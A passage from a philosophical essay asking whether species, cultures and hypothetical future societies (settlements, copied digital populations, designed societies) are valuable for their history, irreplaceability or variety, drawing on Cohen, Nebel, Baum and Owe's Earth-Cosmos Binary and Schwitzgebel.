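Heyd comes close to accepting this proposal. He rejects the idea that cultures are experiments in living, because nobody designs them as experiments, and he says that in this respect they develop more like species. But he stresses that choice and purpose partly drive human history. Religions often have founders, and legislators write laws, so the proposal fits languages better than whole cultures.

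It also has to explain what is good about developing without a plan. One answer is that the results contain more detail than anyone would think to invent. The silent letters in "knight" are left over from sounds that English speakers once pronounced, much as the human tailbone is left over from ancestors with tails. Another answer is that nobody could repeat the process. But, as smallpox shows, a long, unplanned history does not make a thing good. At most it adds value to something already good for other reasons, as a long past can make a good friendship more valuable without improving a bad one.

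The absence of a plan may not matter much either. If historians discovered that a few priests had invented Basque three thousand years ago, its speakers would probably not think it mattered any less. Similarly, many people value dingoes as wildlife, even though dingoes probably descend from dogs that people brought to Australia thousands of years ago. In both cases, the long history since then seems to matter more than the origin.

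If so, we do not have to choose between awe and respect. A species and a culture can each have its own long history, and we can value both for that same reason. Livermore's theory also avoids the choice, but it does so by ignoring history. Livermore considers the extinction of the Neanderthals a grave loss because they probably experienced the world very differently from us. On this view, it doesn't matter whether we call that the loss of a species or of a way of life.

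### Whose interests are at stake?

Heyd thinks the main obstacle to comparing species and cultures is that a culture's claims can be reduced to those of its members, while a species' claims cannot. Few environmentalists think that a particular panda has a right to its traditional way of life; they want to save pandas as a species. But people who defend a culture usually appeal to the rights and interests of its members.

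Sarkar's discussion of human rights supports this. Governments and companies often take land and other resources from indigenous peoples, who resist partly by demanding the right to keep their practices and languages. Sarkar thinks this may be the most compelling argument for protecting cultural diversity, but observes that it rests on human rights, not on diversity. The argument therefore has the advantage of not protecting slavery, even if slavery is what makes a culture different.

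Quebec's language laws are harder to explain in terms of members' interests. The philosopher Charles Taylor discusses them in *Multiculturalism* (Taylor, Appiah and colleagues, 1994). They prevented French speakers and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools, required firms with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and banned commercial signs in other languages. The laws were meant to keep French available to anyone who chose it, as a government might provide clean air or a public park, and also to ensure that people in future would want to use it. Taylor concludes that such policies try to create members of the community as well as serve people who already exist.

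Heyd could appeal to the interests of future French speakers, but his own point about Yiddish newspapers counts against this. If the laws fail, the children will grow up speaking English and may not miss French. He could instead appeal to people alive now, many of whom want their grandchildren to speak French. That would base the claim entirely on members' interests, but it would also weaken it, because immigrant parents who want an English school for their children have interests too. Anyone who thinks Quebec is entitled to make French last indefinitely probably believes that the language's survival is good apart from these interests.

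The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who replies to Taylor in the same book, argues that a state cannot preserve cultures the way it preserves species. A culture lasts only if the people who grow up in it are convinced that they should carry it on, and they must be free to refuse. A government can guarantee water for the pupfish without needing their consent, but it could guarantee a culture's survival only by taking away its members' freedom to leave or change it. Habermas adds that cultures in modern societies survive by changing, often by borrowing from strangers or accepting criticism from their own members, so a state that protected a culture from change might help to destroy it.

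This is a strong objection to forcing people to keep a culture, but it does not show that the culture matters only because of its members. A friendship can be valuable for its own sake even though nobody may force two people to stay friends. Someone who wants to save a culture for its own sake has fewer permissible ways to do so than someone who wants to save a species of fish.

Heyd's contrast has a similar limit. It shows that cultures can have claims that species cannot, because a culture's members have rights and wishes, but it does not show that cultures lack whatever value species have. There may still be something bad about the loss of a culture after we have counted everyone's interests, as Levy thought when he imagined the assimilation machine. That depends on whether anything has impersonal value, which Heyd's contrast cannot settle.

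Some animals also have cultures, which complicates the contrast further. IUCN, the international conservation union, defines animal culture as information or behaviour that members of a group share and learn from one another. According to *Conserving avian vocal culture*, birds can lose a vocal culture, which may reduce their fitness. For example, a young male with no adults to learn from might sing a song that attracts no mate. Birds can't claim a right to their traditions, but may still find them useful. A bird that fails to breed may not have a worse life, since fitness is not the same as well-being. But if it does, the birds' own interests are a reason to protect their culture, as people's interests often are for human cultures.

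### Similar arguments with different reasons

UNESCO could be right that biological and cultural diversity are both necessary, even if the reasons differ. But then evidence that one is necessary would not necessarily show that the other is. For example, a doctor might recommend a daily walk to one patient for a weak heart and to another for loneliness. A study of hearts would support only the first recommendation, even if both were good advice.

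The argument from unknown uses applies to both species and cultures. A wild plant may yield a drug, and a farming tradition may include a good way of coping with drought, so we have reason to preserve both before we know their uses. But the odds of finding a use may be very different, so we can't infer how often farming traditions will prove useful from how often wild plants yield drugs.

Guilt is a more misleading similarity between species and cultures. Heyd notes that people make special efforts for species they feel guilty about endangering, such as eagles, pandas, elephants and buffaloes, and he compares this to preferential treatment for groups that have suffered discrimination. A government that has suppressed a language may owe something to the speakers' descendants, but it is less clear that anyone owes today's buffaloes anything because hunters shot other buffaloes long ago. The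 guilt may feel the same, but with species the better explanation is probably that people destroyed something valuable, rather than that they owe a debt.

One reason seems to be the same for species and cultures. Sarkar thinks the argument that carries over best is that meeting something unfamiliar can change what people want. A man who visits a marsh to shoot ducks may come home wanting to watch them, and Parekh's traveller may come home with doubts about her own culture. But novels and paintings can change people too, perhaps more than most species do, so this reason does not give species and cultures special status.

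The comparison can also be useful to scholars without showing that anything is valuable. In *Cultural diversity really is like biological diversity*, Wilson, Hartberg and colleagues (2017) defend an approach to religious groups modelled on ecology. The original proposal, *The nature of religious diversity*, recommends setting up field sites like those biologists use, rather than relying only on scales such as how "tight" or "loose" a culture is. This might be an excellent way to study religions even if the world would lose nothing by having fewer of them.

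### What a further comparison has to show

A property such as age, rarity or difference is not specific enough for the transfer test, because harmful things can have it too. Anyone making the comparison must explain why the property is good, or what else must be good before it adds value.

Suppose two hundred people founded a commune with unusual customs last year, and someone defends it by comparing it to Inuit culture. Some reasons for preserving Inuit culture also apply to the commune, because its members may already depend on it for their friendships and plans. Reasons based on a long history don't apply, since the commune has none. Whether it adds much variety depends on which differences count. If its members speak the same language, do the same work and hold the same beliefs as their neighbours, its defender has to explain why their unusual meal and marriage customs matter so much.

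If someone who defends preserving a commune thinks outsiders could learn from it, she needs evidence about communes in particular, because a culture that has survived in the Arctic for centuries may have much more to teach. If she thinks it would be good for the commune to last even after its members lose interest, she is relying on impersonal value.

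## Preserving what exists and creating what does not

People can save pandas or let them die out, but they can do neither with a civilization that does not exist yet. The reasons for preserving species or cultures therefore cannot support founding new societies without an explanation of why valuing what exists should lead anyone to want more of it.

### Cohen's defence of existing value

G. A. Cohen, the owner of the 46-year-old eraser, was a socialist, but in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) he defended a conservative bias towards keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with something better. He distinguished two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it. Someone can value it as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to her, as Cohen valued his eraser. He also said, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given instead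 of shaping everything to their own aims.

In Cohen's view, a curator who melts down a fine statue whenever the bronze would make a slightly better one cares about beauty but not about any particular statue. He values each statue only as a container for beauty, so he treats something valuable as an end as if it were merely a means. Anyone who cares about the statue itself has some reason to keep it, even if its replacement would be slightly more beautiful.

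*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the bias with a family who should not exchange their arthritic old dog for a livelier puppy. But Cohen accepted that a large enough gain can justify a replacement, though people should still regret what they lose. He did not say how large the gain must be, and *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes an early draft in which he asks readers not to expect an answer. This is a serious gap if future civilizations could be vastly better than present ones.

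Cohen's argument gives no reason to create anything. The curator fails to respect the statue he melts down, but when a sculptor never starts a statue, there is no statue for him to fail to respect. Cohen could still think it good to make a new statue for its beauty, but that would be an ordinary reason to add value to the world, independent of his bias. Applied to civilizations, the bias is a reason not to replace the societies on Earth with superior ones, but not a reason to create the settlement, the copied population or the designed society.

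The argument for preserving what exists may even be a reason for founders to be careful. Once a designed society exists and is valuable, people have a reason to keep it, even if they later think of a better use for the same resources. Founders who start a hundred societies leave their successors with a hundred to look after, and may wish they had waited for a better plan.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees that we should care about valuable things and not just their value, but doubts that this justifies the bias. Suppose someone loses one of Princess Diana's dresses while acquiring another that matters to her just as much and in the same way. She can value both dresses for their own sake without thinking she has much to regret. The bias also seems to protect too many things. Nobody has a reason to make a sandcastle last forever, and although a pleasant sensation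 is good in itself, most people would happily exchange it for a more pleasant one.

Nebel proposes instead that we have reason to preserve a thing if it is worth caring about for its own sake and lasting would be good *for it*. Pleasure does not qualify because it is good for the person who feels it, but nothing can be good for the pleasure itself. The Nazi Party might benefit from lasting, but it does not qualify because it is not worth caring about. This principle gives no reason to create things either, because Nebel relies on the common view that existing cannot be better for someone than never having existed, and extends it to other things that can do well or badly.

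The principle protects a civilization only if a society can do well or badly apart from how its members do. Nebel is inclined to think that ecosystems and friendships can, but the doubts about whether a species has interests apply to them too. If only the members have interests, the principle protects them but not their society.

Pugh and colleagues suggest that much of the appeal of Cohen's view comes from the history of the things it would preserve. Suppose Michelangelo had carved his David from a very rare material and could now break it up to make an even better Eve. Many people would want him to leave David alone. Now suppose he had enough material left to make Eve as well, but as soon as he finished it, he thought of a still better statue that he could make only by destroying Eve. The case for destroying Eve seems much stronger than the case for destroying David, although both statues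 exist. Pugh and colleagues attribute the difference to David's unique heritage.

Attachment could also explain the difference, because nobody has had time to grow fond of Eve. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the conservative bias on people's attachment to things in their lives and the pain of losing them. To separate attachment from age, suppose that workmen this morning dug up an equally fine statue that had lain forgotten for two thousand years. Many people would hesitate to break it up for a slightly better one, though nobody is attached to it, so age seems to count for something. But attachment would protect a new society much sooner than age would, since its members might care deeply about it within a few years.

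### Making new kinds of life

Synthetic biologists, who design and build organisms, may one day create new species as well as help save existing ones. *Synthetic life and biodiversity* (2017) takes no position on whether biodiversity is valuable, but claims that if it is, this suggests that increasing it would be good, not just conserving it.

That does not follow for every kind of value. Someone who thinks it important to keep promises has no reason to make extra promises just to keep them. But anyone who values variety for its own sake should welcome a new kind wherever it comes from. The claim is therefore plausible if biodiversity matters as variety, but not if it matters because of each species' history.

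Boldt (2013), in *Do we have a moral obligation to synthesize organisms to increase biodiversity?*, considers two attitudes that might underlie the belief that biodiversity has intrinsic value. The first is awe or admiration for forms of life that people did not make. This attitude is a reason to protect existing species, but it gives synthetic ones no intrinsic value, so it cannot support a duty to create them.

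The second attitude is a sense of kinship with other living things, which can extend to synthetic organisms because they are alive too. Boldt accepts that kinship could require people to create new species in some circumstances. But kinship gives more support to changing organisms through contact with them than to building them from scratch. Dogs, which changed over thousands of years of living with people, may be an example. Boldt concludes that neither attitude supports a general duty to synthesize species for the sake of biodiversity.

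If kinship works similarly for societies, it would give us more reason to let them change through contact with one another, or to send out settlers, than to design a society from nothing. It would not rule out designing one, since its members might be enough like us to count as kin.

A preference for variety does not settle how long the things that vary should exist. *On becoming extinct* (Lenman, 2002) points out that someone can value biodiversity while life exists without wanting life to continue forever. Similarly, one can think that a dinner should have several dishes without wanting it to last all night. Any future with societies in it may be better if they differ, but it does not follow that there should be societies at every time or in every galaxy. Lenman thinks that from an impersonal perspective it does not matter when humanity dies out, and that people want successors for personal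 reasons, such as the hope that someone will remember their work.

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) discusses a less personal reason: humanity has final value, and trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. Like Cohen's bias, this reason concerns something that already exists, but it could indirectly support founding a new society. If an asteroid were about to make Earth uninhabitable, founding one elsewhere might be the only way for humanity to continue.

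Whether the copied population would also continue humanity depends on what humanity is. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that how we define humanity is connected with what we value about it. Someone who values human reasoning and affection might think that a million copies of a human mind continue humanity, while someone who values biological descent would probably disagree.

### Three civilizations and four properties

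Defenders of species and languages argue that these have a long history, were not designed by humans and cannot be replaced. Boldt also discusses kinship. The table applies these four properties to the settlement some centuries after its founding, and to the other two societies when they begin.

| | Settlement | Copied population | Designed society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long history | Yes: it has centuries of its own | Borrowed: all the copies share the original mind's past | No: its past starts on its first day |
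| Independence of design | Mostly: nobody planned how its language and customs would develop | Partly: an operator chose to make the copies, but may not have designed the mind | No: planners settled nearly everything |
| Irreplaceability | Yes: nobody could repeat its history | Low: the operator could make the same copies again | Low: planners could follow the same plan again |
| Kinship | Yes: its members descend from people on Earth | Yes, if the original mind was human or very like a human one | Perhaps: its members may have little in common with us |

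The arguments for preservation apply best to the settlement, but they would have applied less well at the start. The first settlers bring old languages and festivals with them, so they have a long history from the beginning, but they share most of it with people who stayed on Earth. If the settlement failed in its first year, the settlers might die, but hardly any culture would be lost.

The other two can change as well. After 250 years, the designed society would have as long a past as the United States has now. Its members would have coined words, broken rules and started quarrels that the planners never foresaw, which would make it less a product of the plan and harder to repeat. The copies could drift apart and develop customs that the original mind never had. If people would value Basque as much after learning that priests had invented it, a planned beginning should not count against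 a society that has lasted for thousands of years.

Whether we have a reason to found societies now so that there will be old ones later depends on why a long history matters. If old societies make the world better, founding one is a slow way to improve it. If a long history only gives people a reason not to destroy the things that have one, as may be true of Diana's dress, it gives nobody a reason to found a society.

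### Restored dunes, wolves and languages

Whether something is irreplaceable depends on whether people can bring it back once it is lost. In *Faking Nature* (1982), the philosopher Robert Elliot discussed mining companies that promise to restore a landscape afterwards, using sand mining on Fraser Island, off Queensland, as one example. Even if a company restored the dunes and plants so well that no visitor could tell the difference, Elliot thought the result would be worth less than the original, much as a perfect forgery is worth less than a real Vermeer. For him, part of a wild place's value lies in its unbroken natural history. He accepted that some natural things, such as diseases, are not good, and that a restored landscape is better than a ruined one.

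Forgeries are objectionable partly because forgers deceive people, whereas a mining company could put up a sign explaining what it had done. Many people would still prefer the original dunes, so deception cannot fully explain the preference for originals. But a restored dune may share more of the original's history than a forgery does. If the company sows seeds it gathered there before mining, the new plants descend from the old ones.

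Cohen's bias has an odd implication when someone could recover a lost original. Nebel imagines that scholars discover a fake by the medieval philosopher Averroes of the missing second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. They should exchange it for the real one if they could, but the bias favours keeping the fake because it is the book that exists.

The dispute about the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than ten thousand years ago, was partly about what counts as the original. In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, an American company, announced it had brought the species back. Its scientists had studied DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull, made 20 edits to the genome of grey wolf cells, and used the cells to clone three pups. Beth Shapiro, the company's chief scientist, argued that animals that look like dire wolves can be called dire wolves. Many biologists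 disagreed, and specialists at IUCN concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor substitutes for them. Shapiro later described them as grey wolves with 20 edits.

Anyone who values species as lineages, as Rolston does, should side with the critics, because the pups descend from grey wolves. The Pyrenean ibex is a better candidate, because its clone had the right ancestry. The last ibex of that kind died in 2000, and three years later scientists cloned her from frozen cells, though the clone lived for only about seven minutes. Someone who values only variety need not care about ancestry, only about how much the pups differ from other wolves, and 20 edits probably do not make them very different. On that view, the company might have done better to make a stranger animal that had never existed.

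Revived languages are usually further from the original than a clone is, but people seem to mind less. Cornish had lost its traditional speakers by about 1800. In the twentieth century, enthusiasts reconstructed it from medieval plays and other records, though they had to guess at much of the pronunciation and find words for modern things. Hebrew had no native speakers for well over a thousand years, but Jews kept praying, reading and writing in it, and in the late nineteenth century families in Palestine began raising children in it. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann argues that the result is a hybrid of Hebrew and the languages its first speakers already knew, especially Yiddish. If he is right, modern Hebrew is somewhat like Colossal's wolves, but few people would call it a fake for that reason.

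One reason for the difference may be that people revive languages for themselves. The Osage who learned their language after 2005 have made their effort part of its history, whereas a wolf pup has no interest in resembling a dire wolf. Another reason may be that people can learn a language from books and recordings as well as from their parents, so a period without fluent speakers need not completely break the connection with the past, though it may break the tradition of everyday speech.

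### Societies that someone could store

A digital society would be much easier to bring back than a language, because someone could save a complete record of it. Suppose its operator stops it, stores its exact state and restarts it a century later. Its members notice no gap, and the society seems to have lost only a hundred years in which it might have developed.

Unlike Yamana, such a society can be replaced. If an accident destroys the running version, the operator can start the stored one, and the society ends for good only when someone deletes the last file. A person who objected to stopping it only because it was irreplaceable would therefore have no objection while a good file remained. She might still agree with Rolston that a living process is what matters, and a file that nobody runs does not develop any more than the smallpox virus does in its freezer.

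Saved copies also go out of date. If the last one is fifty years old when the accident happens, restoring it brings back the society of fifty years ago. The customs that arose and the people born since then are gone. The less the society had changed, the less is lost, just as losing a dialect matters less if a very similar one survives.

A plan can bring back a kind of society, but continuing a particular society's history requires a record of that society. If the designed society were rebuilt from its plan instead of restored from its file, the new members would remember nothing of the first society, and nothing they did would depend on what its members had done. The rebuilt society would be like a replica of Napoleon's hat, whereas restoring the file would be like fetching the real hat from a cupboard.

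If a better society needed the same computers, the operator might offer to store the existing society instead of deleting it. Whether this would satisfy Cohen depends on whether a stored society still exists. A piano sonata exists even when nobody is playing it. A society seems more like a conversation, which exists only while people are talking, although a stored society could resume exactly where it stopped.

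A digital society with a complete archive could also face a choice, at any time, between restoring an earlier version of itself and keeping the present one. Nebel imagines that All Souls College, Oxford, which Cohen thought worth preserving, starts admitting undergraduates, hosting children's birthday parties and releasing Christian rock music. If the college could reverse these changes at once, Cohen would surely want it to. Yet his bias favours the college as it now is, as long as it still has some value. Members of a digital society might have good reason to undo a disastrous week. But returning to the society of three centuries ago would end the one they live in, and Nebel notes that loyalty to an original can reasonably fade as people grow attached to what replaced it.

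### Keeping the Earth and remaking the rest

The choice between keeping and replacing could one day apply to everything humanity can reach. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, imagine a genie that will grant humanity one wish. The genie can do anything physically possible, but it cannot work out for itself what is morally good. Baum and Owe think advanced AI or other technology might give people similar powers.

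People could ask the genie for *radical optimization*, which means rearranging matter to produce as much moral value as possible, for example by turning a planet into a giant mind that feels very happy. But humans did not evolve to be as valuable as possible, so the genie might replace them too. Baum and Owe ask whether people should accept a replacement that is superior in every morally relevant respect if it means that all humans die.

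Under the *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, people would preserve Earth and some region around it for the life already there, and radically optimize everything else they can reach. The proposal leaves open where the boundary should be, what to optimize for, and how to run Earth.

Baum and Owe's main argument is that each side would give up little under this compromise. The Milky Way contains at least a hundred billion stars, and the universe at least a hundred billion galaxies. If all those galaxies were within reach and equally useful, the optimizers would give up no more than a billionth of one per cent of the total by setting aside the whole Milky Way. Even if only a small part of the universe is accessible, that part could be far larger than the region set aside. Life on Earth has done almost nothing outside the Solar System except send out five probes. The compromise might also prevent a war between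 people who want to preserve humanity and people who want to replace it.

It is also a form of insurance. An AI told to maximize happiness might fill the universe with worthless smiley faces, but Earth would still have value if the boundary held.

People who think we should create as much value as possible can object to exempting the Earth from that goal. Someone who values ecosystems for their richness might rather turn a desert into a forest than preserve the desert. Baum and Owe reject favouring any species just for being that species, and admit that they cannot definitively refute the objection to exempting the Earth.

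Cohen's bias could help them, because it favours existing valuable things of any kind, not humans in particular. But a large enough gain in value can outweigh it, and an optimized Earth might be many times as valuable as the present one. The fact that Earth is a tiny part of the universe does not answer this objection, because a small share of a large total can still be a large amount, as with Sober's ten million species.

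Other critics might want to preserve the whole universe. Rolston and others have argued that natural processes matter even on lifeless planets. Barren planets have long histories that nobody designed or could repeat, so they do better on those three tests than any of the model civilizations. Baum and Owe reply that turning Earth into a dead planet would be almost unthinkable, and that turning dead planets into Earths seems clearly good. The first judgement does not establish the second, because one can oppose destroying a living world without thinking there should be more of them. But if barren planets have little value apart from their history, even a modest reason to create something better might be enough to justify transforming them.

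Baum and Owe also consider letting optimized beings live among us. These beings might solve some of our problems or keep us as pets, but Baum and Owe doubt that this would preserve much of life on Earth as it is now. A more technical objection is that if the future could contain infinite value, adding or removing a finite amount may not change the total. This problem would affect every theory that adds up value across space and time, and Baum and Owe leave it unresolved.

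The boundary would largely determine where settlers could go. If it enclosed only the Solar System, they could not go to other stars unless they had some part in the optimization. If it enclosed the Milky Way, they would have billions of stars to choose from. A designed society would be allowed outside the boundary only if it was, or was part of, the most valuable use of its share of matter.

Optimized societies could later need protection themselves. Suppose an AI remakes the region nearest Earth, moves outwards, and then discovers a better method. Going back to remake the first region would mean replacing its inhabitants, the same problem that people on Earth faced. Baum and Owe suggest that the AI could leave the first region alone and use the new method further out, producing a series of rings around the Earth. A society created as the best available design would then survive after a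 better one was found. Cohen's bias supports this, although the *Eve* example suggests that the reason to preserve the first region would be weak if the AI discovered the better method the day after remaking it.

In other versions of the proposal, groups with different moral views each receive part of the universe, or people preserve other inhabited planets as well as Earth. People could also postpone the decision while they think about it. Waiting would lose whatever value the optimized regions could have produced in the meantime, but people can still transform a planet later if they leave it alone now.

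## Thought experiments about variety in distant worlds

If people or their machines settle other solar systems, they will have to decide how different the new societies should be. On Earth, variety is nearly always useful to somebody, so it is hard to tell whether variety also matters for its own sake. Several philosophers have therefore imagined worlds that nobody on Earth could ever see or use.

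### A planet behind the galactic core

In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to a draft paper by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who argue that it is useful for people to care about different things. When they do, some try to cure cancer, others help the homeless, and a few develop unusual moral ideas that may turn out to be right, as the abolition of slavery did. Schwitzgebel thinks this diversity is also good for its own sake, because diversity in general is.

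He imagines a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or interact with, because the galactic core is in the way. He asks what we would hope for there, apart from any benefit to us, and expects most readers to agree on four things:

1. The planet has life and is not a sterile rock.
2. It has many kinds of life, such as its own versions of reefs, beetles and bats, and not only microbes.
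3. Some of its inhabitants use language, make art, invent games and wonder where the stars came from.
4. These inhabitants differ in their intellectual, aesthetic and ethical opinions.

Schwitzgebel admits that he has not argued for any of this. He has only described it vividly, hoping that readers already accept it, and he has no reply to someone who prefers the rock.

The first three steps provide less evidence about variety than they seem to. The first compares life with no life. In *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos* (2023), Schwitzgebel discussed a pessimist who would choose the rock because it contains the least suffering and vice. Schwitzgebel saw no good way to show that pleasure outweighs pain in the universe, so he appealed to the value of flourishing lives instead. He and the pessimist would disagree in the same way about a planet with only one species.

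The second step adds variety, but it also adds beauty, complexity and probably feeling. We can isolate variety by comparing two oceans that each hold a billion equally contented squid, one with a single species and the other with a thousand. Many people would probably prefer the second ocean, but much less strongly than they prefer a rainforest to slime. The third step adds new abilities, which a perfectly uniform society could also have. Schwitzgebel used the same three steps in 2023 to defend the value of complex life and societies, but did not add one about differences of opinion.

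Most of the conclusion about diversity therefore depends on the fourth step, which is also the weakest. Readers who picture a planet where everyone agrees may imagine censorship or boredom, either of which would make the inhabitants' lives worse. Also, if some ethical opinions are true, disagreement means that somebody is mistaken. A reader's comment on the post gives the example of a runaway trolley that someone can divert by pulling a lever. If there is a right answer about whether to pull it, it seems odd to hope, for the sake of variety, that some people will get it wrong.

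Schwitzgebel gives two reasons for including ethics. The first is that many ethical questions have no single best answer. This may make disagreement about them acceptable, but it does not make disagreement better than agreement, and it is no reason to want disagreement about slavery. The second is that people's ethical values are part of how they live. A farmer, an athlete and a civil rights lawyer care about different things, and giving them all the same values would make their lives more alike. The second reason is better for anyone who already wants the planet to have many ways of life, though it makes ethical disagreement a side effect of something good.

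Baum and Owe also find moral diversity puzzling. They can see it as another part of what makes human society special, but people who are confident in their own moral views will think those who disagree are pursuing worse ends.

### Objects that outlast the universe

Baum and Owe's own cases start with objects much simpler than societies. In one, the universe is about to turn to dust and vanish, and humanity can save three objects in an indestructible capsule that nobody will ever open. If the only options are cups, balls and shoes, Baum and Owe would send one of each rather than three cups. They think a second cup would add less value than the first, and a third even less.

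But these objects would be the last relics of humanity, so they might matter for the same reason as Napoleon's hat. In the next version, the choice is between blarghs, criftulas and dombits, which have never existed before and can exist only inside the capsule. Nobody knows anything about them except that they differ from one another. Baum and Owe would still take one of each. They would also hope for that result if a random process picked the objects, so the value does not seem to depend on anyone's choice. They confidently conclude that diversity has intrinsic value in at least some cases.

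But there is another possible explanation, because we don't know what the objects are. Suppose one of the three kinds is wonderful, the other two are worthless, and nobody knows which is which. Three blarghs would give a one-in-three chance of three wonderful objects and a two-in-three chance of none, while one of each kind guarantees one wonderful object. The expected number is the same, but a cautious person would choose the mixture even if she thought variety had no value. She would also hope for the mixture if the objects were picked at random.

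Pebbles from a dead planet would rule out both explanations, since they are not human relics and hold no surprises. Would it be better to save a piece of quartz, a piece of basalt and a piece of granite than three pieces of granite? Baum and Owe would presumably say yes, but many people may not care. In *The Intrinsic Value of Self-Knowledge* (2015), Schwitzgebel says he would not mind adding or removing seas of iron in a planet's core, unless this affected the inhabitants. If a core of several metals would be no better than one of iron, then variety is not valuable in everything. It could still be valuable among things that already matter, such as animals or societies.

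Baum and Owe also put living things and people in the capsule, and stipulate that the occupants live equally well whatever company they have. They again prefer the more varied group. The legal scholar Patrick Shin had argued that it would be absurd to care about the racial diversity of a violent gang. Baum and Owe answer that if the last three people in existence had to be bank robbers, and their lives would go equally well either way, it would be better for them to be racially diverse. They are much less sure about a capsule full of people in agony.

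### A box that maximizes variety

Three objects are too few to show whether there can be too much variety. Baum and Owe therefore imagine a box that makes its contents as diverse as possible and changes nothing else about them. It can hold the whole Milky Way or more, and using it takes no effort.

They find it difficult to decide whether to use the box. More of a good thing should be better, but perhaps a moderate amount of variety is best, as in a painting that is neither plain nor a mess. They favour using the box. They suspect that the preference for moderation comes from artistic taste, from the harm that too much variety does in real ecosystems (which may have been McShane's worry), or from the difficulty people have in grasping very complex systems.

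The point about human minds also weakens their own answer, because people who cannot grasp an extremely varied world cannot judge that it is better. Livermore similarly warns that our intuitions about "hyperdiverse" worlds may be as unreliable as our intuitions about enormous populations.

Anyone using the box would also need to know which kind of diversity it maximizes, because different definitions lead to different results. Suppose all humans go in, and everyone comes out speaking one shared language and one other. The box could give each person a different second language, unrelated to all the rest. Or it could create a large family of related languages, or give some languages many speakers and others few.

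Giving everyone a different language would create about eight billion languages, but each person, like Boa Senior, would have nobody to speak theirs with. If languages matter partly because communities use them, the box cannot add this much variety without taking away something else of value.

Given 100 objects, Baum and Owe would choose about 80 to 90 types rather than 100, so that some types could be more common than others. A collection with exactly one of everything has a uniform pattern, and they want variety in the pattern as well as among the objects. They feel the same about connections. They would link every pair in a group of three, but leave some pairs in a larger group unlinked, so that some members had more links than others. They stress that these preferences are tentative.

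By Stirling's measure, the choice of 80 to 90 types slightly reduces diversity. For example, if 72 types have one member each, 11 have two and 2 have three, there are 85 types and *D* is 0.493, compared with 0.495 for 100 types. The choice also fits awkwardly with Baum and Owe's reply to the objection about poverty, which put types ahead of amounts, since here they give up types for more varied amounts. Their preference for the pattern may also be a matter of taste, because only someone looking at the whole collection could notice it.

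### Variety against welfare

The capsule and the box cannot show how much variety matters, because nothing else is at stake in them and even a slight value placed on variety would decide the choice. Baum and Owe therefore return to the genie that can rearrange the whole universe, and assume that it makes no mistakes.

One small arrangement of matter might produce more well-being than any other of its size. If so, a genie told to maximize well-being would fill the universe with copies of it. Baum and Owe note that this idea of "tiling" the universe appeared in early discussions of advanced AI, which included little about diversity. A tiled universe might contain as much well-being as possible but would have very little variety.

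Baum and Owe disagree about how much weight to give diversity. One would maximize well-being, or whatever else has intrinsic value, and use diversity only as a tiebreaker. The other would give diversity a little weight of its own. Both think diversity should not be very important when other intrinsic values are at stake, though they list this among their less certain findings.

The invented scores below show how the two views can lead to different choices. The combined score gives well-being 98 per cent of the weight and variety 2 per cent.

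| Future | Well-being | Variety | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One society repeated everywhere | 100 | 0 | 98.0 |
| The same society with minor differences | 100 | 10 | 98.2 |
| Many kinds of society | 99 | 90 | 98.8 |
| As much variety as possible | 90 | 100 | 90.2 |

Someone who uses variety as a tiebreaker would choose minor differences over exact repetition, because the two are equal in well-being. Someone who uses the combined score would accept slightly less well-being to have many kinds of society, but neither person would choose as much variety as possible.

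A tiebreaker matters more when ties are more common. If one design is even slightly better than the rest, the genie will fill the universe with it. But if people's well-being depends mainly on things like health, friendship and interesting work, countless designs might do equally well while differing in language, music and customs. The genie could then use all of them without any loss of well-being, and even a tiebreaker would produce a very varied universe.

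However, giving even a small weight to variety can mean losing a lot of well-being. If a hundred billion stars each had an equally prosperous society, giving up 1 per cent of the total well-being for the sake of variety would lose as much as leaving a billion of those stars empty.

Moore also found that something he valued in isolation mattered little beside other things. In *The Ideal*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he still thought that beauty had some value if nobody ever saw it, but he called this value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. Schwitzgebel says that a rich plurality of forms of existence has "immense value", but he is comparing it with an empty void. Much of that value may come from the lives themselves rather than the differences between them, so he may not disagree with Baum and Owe.

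### The person who imagines the planet

Nobody watches the distant planet, but readers have to picture it, and a planet full of reefs, rainforests and arguments is more enjoyable to picture than a uniform one. Schwitzgebel thinks diversity is beautiful, but that beauty is only part of why it is valuable, because beauty needs at least an imaginary spectator and the value of diversity does not. Even if he is right, his readers' answers may depend partly on what they enjoy picturing.

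Moore's example of the beautiful world that nobody sees raised the same problem. He used it in *Hedonism*, an earlier chapter of *Principia Ethica*, to reply to Henry Sidgwick, who thought that nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. Moore did consider it rational, and even thought that people would have a duty to make the world more beautiful if they could do nothing better. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* notes that he did not insist on this, and later in the book allowed that unseen beauty might have no value at all.

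Livermore sees no moral difference between Moore's beautiful and ugly worlds, because nobody experiences either. On this view, it would not matter whether the capsule contained three blarghs or one of each object, unless the objects had experiences.

Making the description dull can reduce the influence of the imaginer. The unknown objects do this better than the planet, since nobody can picture a criftula, but caution could still explain people's answers about them. Another option is to describe two planets only as equally happy, one with a single kind of society and the other with fifty. If people's preference for the varied planet became much weaker, this would suggest that the reefs and rainforests had accounted for part of the original preference.

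Having to imagine a case does not make every judgement about it suspect. Most people think agony on the distant planet would be bad, and not only for those who imagine it.

Schwitzgebel conceded in *The Intrinsic Value of Self-Knowledge* that such thought experiments reveal only what he regards as valuable. A reader commenting on the philosopher Walter Veit's reply to Schwitzgebel suggests that so many people may like diversity because humans evolved to respond to life, complexity and variation, which tended to go with resilience. If so, people might still like variety even where it is useless, just as they still like sweetness in a diet drink.

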